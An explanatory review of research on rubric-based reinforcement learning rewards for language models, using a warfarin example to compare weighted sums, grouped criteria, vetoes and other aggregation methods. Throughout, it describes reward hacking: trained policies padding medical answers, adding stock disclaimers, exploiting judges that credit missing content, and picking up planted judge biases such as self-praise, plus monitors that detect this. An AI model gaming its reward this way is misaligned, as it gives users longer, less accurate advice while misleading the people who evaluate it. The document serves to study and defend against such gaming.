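
Suppose the policy writes fuller versions of the two warfarin answers. Both now give the target range for the clotting test and warn about other medicines, but only answer A lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care.

| Group | Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Urgent signs | 4 | met | not met |
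| Safety | Other medicines | 2 | met | met |
| Explanation | Why the tests are necessary | 5 | met | met |
| Explanation | Target range | 3 | met | met |
| Daily life | Diet | 2 | not met | met |
| Daily life | Follow-up | 2 | not met | met |
| Daily life | Reassurance | 1 | not met | met |
| | Weighted sum | 19 | 14/19 = 0.74 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| | Groups | 19 | 14/19 = 0.74 | 13/19 = 0.68 |

B scores higher under the sum because diet, follow-up and reassurance are together worth 5 points, while the urgent signs are worth only 4. With groups, B also loses its 2 points for other medicines because its safety group is incomplete, so A scores higher.

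The result depends on which criteria share a group. If the urgent signs had their own group and other medicines moved to the daily-life group, B would lead by 0.79 to 0.63. A group with one criterion works like a criterion in a weighted sum. A would also lose its credit for warning about other medicines because it doesn't mention diet.

### Why a sum favours cheap criteria

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the reward no matter how hard it is to meet or what else the answer contains. Suppose the policy mentions follow-up in half its answers and lists the urgent signs in half. Learning to add a stock sentence about follow-up to every answer raises the average reward by 0.5 × 2/19, or about 0.05. If the same amount of training would raise the share of answers that list the urgent signs only to 60%, the average reward would rise by 0.1 × 4/19, or about 0.02, even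 though the urgent signs have twice the weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about medical advice in general. To remind someone to drink water, a model needs little beyond what it learned before reinforcement learning, but deciding who needs emergency care takes reasoning that a small model often lacks. The argument is about which behaviour would maximise the reward, and it does not prove that training with GRPO will produce that behaviour.

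Grouping criteria changes how much reward a policy gains by improving on each one. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate of gain for a criterion is its group's share of the total weight multiplied by the chance that the answer satisfies the rest of the group. When the policy already warns about other medicines 90% of the time, the rate for urgent signs rises from 4/19 (0.21) to 0.9 × 6/19 (0.28). If it covers diet and reassurance half the time each, the rate for follow-up falls from 0.11 to 0.07. Groups can also discourage progress on a hard criterion. If the policy warned about other medicines only 10% of the time, the rate for urgent signs would be 0.03.

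### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

To test the argument, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from RubricHub. They ran each main version three times, for 300 steps each, with rewards from a judge model, Doubao-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the trained policies on *coverage*, the ordinary HealthBench score, and *appropriateness*, the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria. Neither set of criteria appeared in training, but the researchers treat coverage as the measure that training optimises because its criteria are the same kind as those used in training.

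| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one holistic rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (the paper's full method) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the emergency referral should not be buried in text. In a repeat of the training with regular checks, most of the damage occurred in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to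 35.9.

Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. ProRubric also rewrites the criteria. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, then rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The policy trained this way answered the question about the baby in 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

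Appropriateness was still 17 points lower after training with ProRubric than in the untrained model. ProRubric adds up the scores for its groups as if they were ordinary criteria, so success in one group can make up for failure in another. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combined the 32 original criteria into four groups. Recognising the emergency was worth 59 of the 233 points, and listing possible causes was worth 118. An answer that failed to send the patient for urgent care could still earn 75% of the reward.

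A single holistic rating did as well as ProRubric on both measures, and it needs no groups or rewriting. Giving partial credit within groups also made little difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results, but it doesn't show that groups have to be scored all or nothing. With a single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, which gave the policy no training signal.

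### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers checked whether something other than the sum was to blame. In this table, β is the strength of the KL penalty.

| Reward and change | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
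| Weighted sum, β = 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, β = 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Changing the weights did not help, although the new ones tripled the value of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, and penalised unnecessary tests. A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness by keeping the policy from learning much. The setup in the last row looks like a better compromise than ProRubric alone, since it keeps most of the untrained model's appropriateness and nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage.

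Appropriateness scores fell under each judge, but by different amounts. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7, ProRubric at 20.3 and the weighted sum at 14.4. The fall was only 8.2 points under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, compared with 28.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the weighted-sum policy in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 94%. No clinician graded the trained policies, but on an earlier set of physicians' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another.

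The training questions did not cause the problem either. Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's sample answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model, and roughly matched ProRubric's coverage. It was therefore the better method for medical advice, although it lowered accuracy on the MedQA exam questions by 5.7 points. It also requires good answers to copy, which RubricHub chose by keeping the sample that scored best on the rubric out of six.

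Another result fits a rival explanation, that the rubrics were missing criteria. Adding one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. This is nearly as much as groups achieved, though the added criterion is almost exactly what the test measures. Mahmoud and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar reversal they found.

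### Edits tested before training

The researchers also measured what each reward encourages, without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Holistic rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
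| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With a weighted sum, an answer that drops its most important advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points. Under ProRubric, the effects of these two changes on the score roughly cancel out. This is better, but removing the key advice still lowers the score very little, which may help explain why ProRubric did not restore appropriateness. A developer could run this test on any scoring program with a few thousand judge calls.

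### Science, dialogue and writing

The fall was smaller in other fields. The researchers trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, then judged all four fields by the same general criteria, such as whether an answer puts the main request first and avoids padding. These are the changes from the untrained model:

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
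| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The edits suggest that medicine did worst because naming an item there earned 32% as much as adding real substance, compared with 13% in dialogue and nothing measurable in science or writing. A science criterion may require a derivation, so a policy can't satisfy it by mentioning a term. The science policy instead added correct but unrequested material. Grouping the original science criteria or rating them holistically recovered no more than about 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered as well as the aggregation.

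It is debatable whether the longer science answers were worse. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked them over the untrained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna nearly always picked the untrained model's answers when it chose a winner. The researchers have no firm explanation for why the writing improved.

### Vetoes and adjustable weights

A veto protects an essential criterion more strictly than a group does. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by zero if an answer breaks any of its hard constraints. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does the same when an answer about an image fails an essential criterion. If the urgent-signs criterion were essential, B would score 0 and A would keep 0.74. But one wrong verdict from the judge could reduce a good answer's reward to zero, as with the gate on low F1 scores for clinical notes.

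In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models with several rules for combining criteria. Their own method starts from fixed weights and multiplies each by roughly (1 − P)², where P is how fully the better answers in the current group satisfy the criterion. Criteria that the policy still meets poorly therefore count for relatively more. The table shows HealthBench scores, with the better of two versions given for fixed weights and likewise for adjusted weights.

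| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.3 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Veto | 38.3 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.2 | 45.9 | 54.5 |
| Fixed weights | 40.7 | 47.4 | 56.0 |
| Adjusted weights | 42.2 | 48.8 | 57.4 |

Both strict rules did worse than a fixed sum here, which seems to conflict with ProRubric's results. However, HealthBench scores answers by adding up points, so it favours policies trained to collect them. Huang and colleagues did not report a separate measure of appropriateness, and the weighted sum also looked successful in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* when judged on coverage alone.

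*CompoWorld* (2026) also shifts weight toward criteria that answers often miss, though this cannot help with a criterion that every sampled answer fails. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward within the group before adding them, because adding first can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. This also favours answers that meet a criterion most other answers miss.

A criterion's effective weight may also differ from its assigned weight. When a judge gives a continuous score for each criterion, the criterion's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the average gap between the scores of answers that meet it and answers that do not. If that gap were 0.5 for urgent signs and 1.0 for diet, weights of 4 and 2, respectively, would have the same effect. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used correct labels to make all the gaps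 equal. The share of answer sets that a Mistral-7B judge ranked perfectly unexpectedly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because enlarging a small gap also enlarges the noise around it. Their remedy is to limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

### Criteria that depend on one another

An answer should get credit for some criteria only if it also meets another criterion. If an answer gives the wrong target range for a clotting test, its advice on what to do when a result falls outside that range is worth little and may be dangerous. Adding up the scores for each criterion still gives credit for the advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this *false credit propagation* in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. The same problem occurs with penalties, for example when an answer loses points for omitting a medical disclaimer even though it gave no medical advice.

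Their method, GEAR, has a language model map the dependencies in each rubric before training. If p is the judge's score for a criterion and r is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, then

adjusted score = p × (r + (1 − r) × λ)

Here λ is the share of the second criterion's credit that is kept when the first criterion fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the second criterion would no longer apply. Suppose the judge scores the target range 0.1 and the advice that depends on it 0.9. With a strong dependency, the advice counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. *Hard gating* would give it 0, and a plain sum would give it 0.9.

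On 500 HealthBench conversations, a Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 56.7 with the plain sum, 54.6 with hard gating and 62.9 with GEAR. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Hard gating probably did badly because it discards legitimate credit when the judge makes a mistake. On 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating kept 23% of the deserved credit, while GEAR kept 65%. In blind comparisons of 250 pairs, people preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties, though they judged fit to the rubric rather than medical accuracy.

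Lv and colleagues also report that GEAR cut undeserved credit by 96.5%. This figure measures the adjusted scores, which the formula lowers by design, so the benchmark results are better evidence. A randomly rearranged dependency map scored 55.8, below the plain sum, which shows that the dependencies have to be right. A simpler method, writing each condition into the criterion itself and then using an ordinary sum, achieved about half the gain. It raised the average over three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

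GEAR might not fix the warfarin example. Diet advice is valid whether or not an answer lists the signs of bleeding, so an accurate map would not link the two, and B would keep its points.

### Weights from item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate a student's ability from the particular questions the student got right. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria as exam questions and the quality of an answer, z, as the ability to estimate:

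chance of meeting a criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination a controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the quality z that best fits all the verdicts on an answer, pulled slightly toward the average. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards.

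With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the new method raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets to 75.1%, from 73.4% with the weighted sum. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, reached 74.3%. On two other models the new method made almost no difference (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and each result comes from a single training run. Its answers were shorter on every model and dataset, so longer answers do not explain the gain.

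The method also saves money, because its estimates show which criteria would be most informative about the current answers. Judging only half the criteria, chosen this way, gave results within 0.1 points of the weighted sum over all criteria. The weighted sum lost 2.3 points when it used a random half.

This kind of weighting is based on how informative a criterion is, which is different from how much it matters. The reward ignores the weights that people assigned, so the 4 points for urgent signs would not count. The theory also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. The warfarin answers fit that assumption poorly, since A is better on safety and B is better on daily life.

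### Variance-aware rewards for heart questions

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, wanted rewards that vary more between answers, since GRPO learns only from differences. They trained Qwen3-14B on heart questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set. Let s be the share of positive points an answer earns, v the share of penalty points it incurs, and n the number of criteria. Their two rewards are

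hybrid = max(0, 15s − 4.5v) + 5 if the answer is perfect

complexity = 20 × max(0, s − 0.5v)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × ln(1 + n) ÷ ln 26)

| Training | Accuracy on 500 heart questions from HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.362 |
| Weighted sum | 0.396 |
| One holistic rating | 0.412 |
| Hybrid | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.502 |

The gains are large, but the explanation for the complexity reward does not work. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the reward's last factor, a bonus for longer rubrics, makes the policy learn more from demanding questions. All answers to a question share a rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. The factor of 20 cancels in the same way.

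The remainder is a slightly curved weighted sum that treats penalties differently. The comparison sum also used fixed weights for each category of criterion instead of the rubric's own points, which could explain part of the gap. The paper's significance tests cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so repeating the training with other random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to the reward.

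## When the score rises and the answers get worse

A scoring program can reward worse answers for two reasons, whatever rule combines the criteria. The judge may credit an answer for something it does not contain, or the criteria may leave out something that matters. For example, answer B to the warfarin question never lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. If the rubric requires those signs and the judge marks the criterion as met, a better judge would correct the mistake. If the rubric does not require them, even a perfect judge will give B full marks.

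Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two causes by first comparing different judges using the same rubrics, then comparing the same judges with and without a rubric.

### Credit for what is not there

The study trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field it trained the model twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which is larger and more expensive to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training and graded the resulting answers. Because the panel and the training judge used the same rubrics, any gap between their scores came from different verdicts on individual criteria.

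The panel is a stronger reference, but it can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria the experts passed and criteria they failed. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B was as close to the experts as the panel was, scoring about 80 in both fields. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A developer who ran this check before training would have seen a gap of about five points and might reasonably have chosen the cheaper judge.

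The difference became much larger during training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and asked how many the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge starts giving credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as a mistake when the panel is split.

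| Field and training judge | Agreement with panel before training (%) | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 19.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

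The exploitation rate is higher than the judge's ordinary error rate because it covers only verdicts that have just changed, which are probably wrong more often. Under the weak judge, the rate rose by about 25 points in medicine whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy did not prevent the problem. The rate could also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements to make, but that probably doesn't explain this rise, since the rate stayed flat under the strong judge.

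The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini still ended up better than it started, at least by the rubrics. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. The score from GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, kept rising throughout, much as a learned reward model's score does during over-optimisation.

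### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The examples below are invented for the warfarin answers.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Gives advice on diet and on other medicines | B's advice about leafy greens, with nothing on medicines |
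| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient to get urgent help for serious bleeding | B's remark that too high a dose causes bleeding |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact point | 29.4% | Says the test measures how long blood takes to clot | A's statement that the test shows whether the dose is right |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. The first kind happened even though the grading prompt required judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

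*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training, deleting whatever satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference. Some of the original credits may have been mistakes, leaving nothing relevant to delete, but those would also be failures by the judge.

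In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. GRPO can favor a safe, vague answer like this over one that asks the question.

### Biases planted in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with this reward:

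reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself, and 0 otherwise. The researchers can still see the ordinary score, so they can tell when the policy starts collecting the bonus at the expense of quality. This happened in six of their eight combinations of bias and training data. The table shows the results for policies trained on HealthBench conversations.

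| Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 42.8 |
| None | | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the policy worse than before training, but it took the longest to appear. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy picks up a shortcut sooner if the shortcut already tends to appear in good answers. Early in training, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were 0.57 times as high among good answers as among poor ones. For phrases of blessing, the ratio was 1.02. The pattern held across the six runs and in repeats with larger and smaller bonuses, although six is a small number. A training run that looks fine after 200 steps may therefore go wrong later.

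Most shortcuts spread quickly once the policy found them. The exception was exploiting a bias toward a strict layout in the instruction-following runs, which spread more slowly. The untrained model could produce that layout only 66% of the time when asked directly, so the policy had to learn to produce it as well as discover that it was rewarded.

The experiment gives clearer causal evidence than the comparison between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B that a biased judge can make training harmful. However, a bonus of 0.5 is large, and natural biases may act more slowly or in combination.

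### What the criteria leave out

To examine the second cause, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy least affected by wrong verdicts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

The graders without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations.

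| Quality | RubricHub prompts: original | RubricHub prompts: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

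The graders' instructions favored concise answers. Graders had to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, before giving an overall score, and to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Correctness ratings also depended on the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would score lower. A patient may well prefer the shorter answer for the same reason, but the 78.4% partly reflects these instructions.

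Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to an imbalance in the rubrics. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. *Presence* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight. *Absence* criteria, which cover false statements and other things an answer should avoid, made up 8.6%. During training, answers met more of the presence criteria (from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the absence criteria (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

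The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of presence criteria met. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

*Rubric Dropout* reproduces a RubricHub rubric that shows how scores can rise while answers get worse. The question asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric's 16 criteria include requirements for a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the injury that each appear at least twice. Two criteria reward a brief answer that keeps to the age range, but a policy can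 score higher by ignoring them.

The imbalance is a plausible explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They ran each setting only once, and no clinician compared the final answers. They also suggest that the effect was weaker on HealthBench because its criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. That cannot explain the smaller fall in the ratings above, because the policy never trained on those criteria and the graders did not see them. The policy's answers to HealthBench conversations did lengthen less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

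The HealthBench result matters for most experiments in this field. As these answers grew longer, their official HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, yet graders without a rubric preferred the original model's answers in 57% of the conversations with a clear winner. HealthBench can help detect a judge's mistakes, but it is much worse at detecting padding because most of its criteria also reward answers for including more.

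### Adjusting scores for length

OpenAI now adjusts its reported HealthBench scores for answer length. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria and may be less useful to readers. OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much length alone adds to a score. The adjustment leaves scores unchanged for answers of 2,000 characters. For each additional 500 characters, it subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 on the full benchmark and 3.92 on the hard version, but only 0.20 on the consensus version.

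The adjustment changes the order of OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Average characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last. Applying the same rate to Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge policy would remove about 8.2 of the 9.6 points it gained on HealthBench. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI derived the rate from its own models and has since updated its version of the benchmark. Still, published gains from rubric training are hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers were.

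Penalising length during training is riskier than adjusting for it afterwards, because the policy determines what gets cut. With a learned reward model, a penalty per token made a policy more confident and less accurate. In the experiment where weighted sums made medical advice worse, halving the length limit made answers much shorter but hardly more appropriate. In the warfarin example, a length penalty would favour answer A over answer B. It would also reward removing A's last sentence, which lists the signs of bleeding, unless a criterion rewarded keeping it.

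### Better verdicts and better criteria

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy for wrong verdicts, and it also reduced the decline in overall quality. GPT-5.4, rating answers without a rubric, scored overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.95 points lower with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the scores dropped by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of these runs, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model's.

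A developer can also make a judge look for evidence. MetaRubric asks for three ratings from 0 to 1 for each criterion and keeps the lowest:

criterion score = the smallest of (satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is the usual verdict. Coverage measures whether the required content is in the answer, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. If a judge rated answer B on the bleeding criterion at 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.1 for coverage and 0.8 for support, B would get 0.1, the lowest of the three. However, the same judge supplies all three ratings, so it could also be wrong about coverage.

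The full method also rewrites unclear criteria and changes their weights during training. For example, "considers the patient's location" would become "asks for the patient's location". A second reward depends on how well a small model can answer factual questions using only the policy's answer. On HealthBench's hard conversations, the method scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher for accuracy than ordinary GRPO across three models. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score of one of those models by 1.2 points, so they account for only part of the gain. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, came within a point of the full method on all three models and beat it on one. Fan and Yoon trained each policy only once, so differences this small are uncertain.

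Another precaution is to hide the expected answer from the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the judge extracts a value from the policy's answer without seeing the correct one, and code compares the two. For warfarin, the judge would report which target range the answer gives, and the code would check it against the leaflet. In a test on questions about images, with faulty answers written to deceive the grader, it wrongly gave credit on 18.0% of criteria, compared with 22.4% when it could see the correct values and 21.2% without the comparison by code. This precaution helps only with criteria that have a definite value to extract.

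None of these changes supplies a missing criterion. The obvious remedy for rubrics that mostly reward the presence of content is to add negative criteria, such as a penalty for false or irrelevant material. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing this and cite an earlier project that added criteria against answers that praised themselves to win over the judge. The evidence so far is mixed. Removing the pitfall criteria from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference, but adding one criterion about scope and relevance recovered some of the appropriateness lost under a weighted sum. Negative criteria are also harder to judge, because confirming that an answer contains nothing false requires checking every claim, while a single passage is enough to confirm that it mentions diet.

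*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing defects in the criteria before training, because methods applied during training leave the defects in place. A clinician who noticed that the warfarin rubric omitted the signs of bleeding could add them by hand before training.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric fixed but ignores a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step, dropping the same ones for every answer in a group. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on steps when that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its advantage.

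The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on HealthBench's hard conversations or a separate set of science questions. Without dropout, Claude's score in medicine peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the positive criteria and Claude only 48.7%. These are Claude's scores, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600:

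| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. In science, a run without dropout, stopped at its peak, would have scored about 10 points higher than the dropout runs did late in training. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none. POW3R also did worse than dropping none, perhaps because its weights concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

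The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, two runs at 50% dropout had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, while the single run without dropout scored 23.2. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, but it drops essential criteria as often as trivial ones. The researchers suggest never dropping criteria that must always count, which would make sense for the one about signs of bleeding, but they have not tested this.

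### Stopping in time

If the best policy appears partway through training, a developer needs a way to recognise it without paying for a panel of frontier models. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early and late answers, and looks for the point where the policy starts to exploit a shortcut. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The better version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors that judged answers one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Each run contained a single planted bias, which is probably easier to recognise than the mixture of biases in a real judge.

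Mahmoud and colleagues' *self-internalization gap* needs no judge at all. It measures whether the policy has learned to write, unprompted, what it would write if it could see the rubric. The policy first answers each prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds each of those answers, with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

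If the averages are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answers written with the rubric in view, but without seeing the rubric. Those answers make a good target because even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, while the best score without seeing it, after training with GPT-4o-mini, was 0.38.

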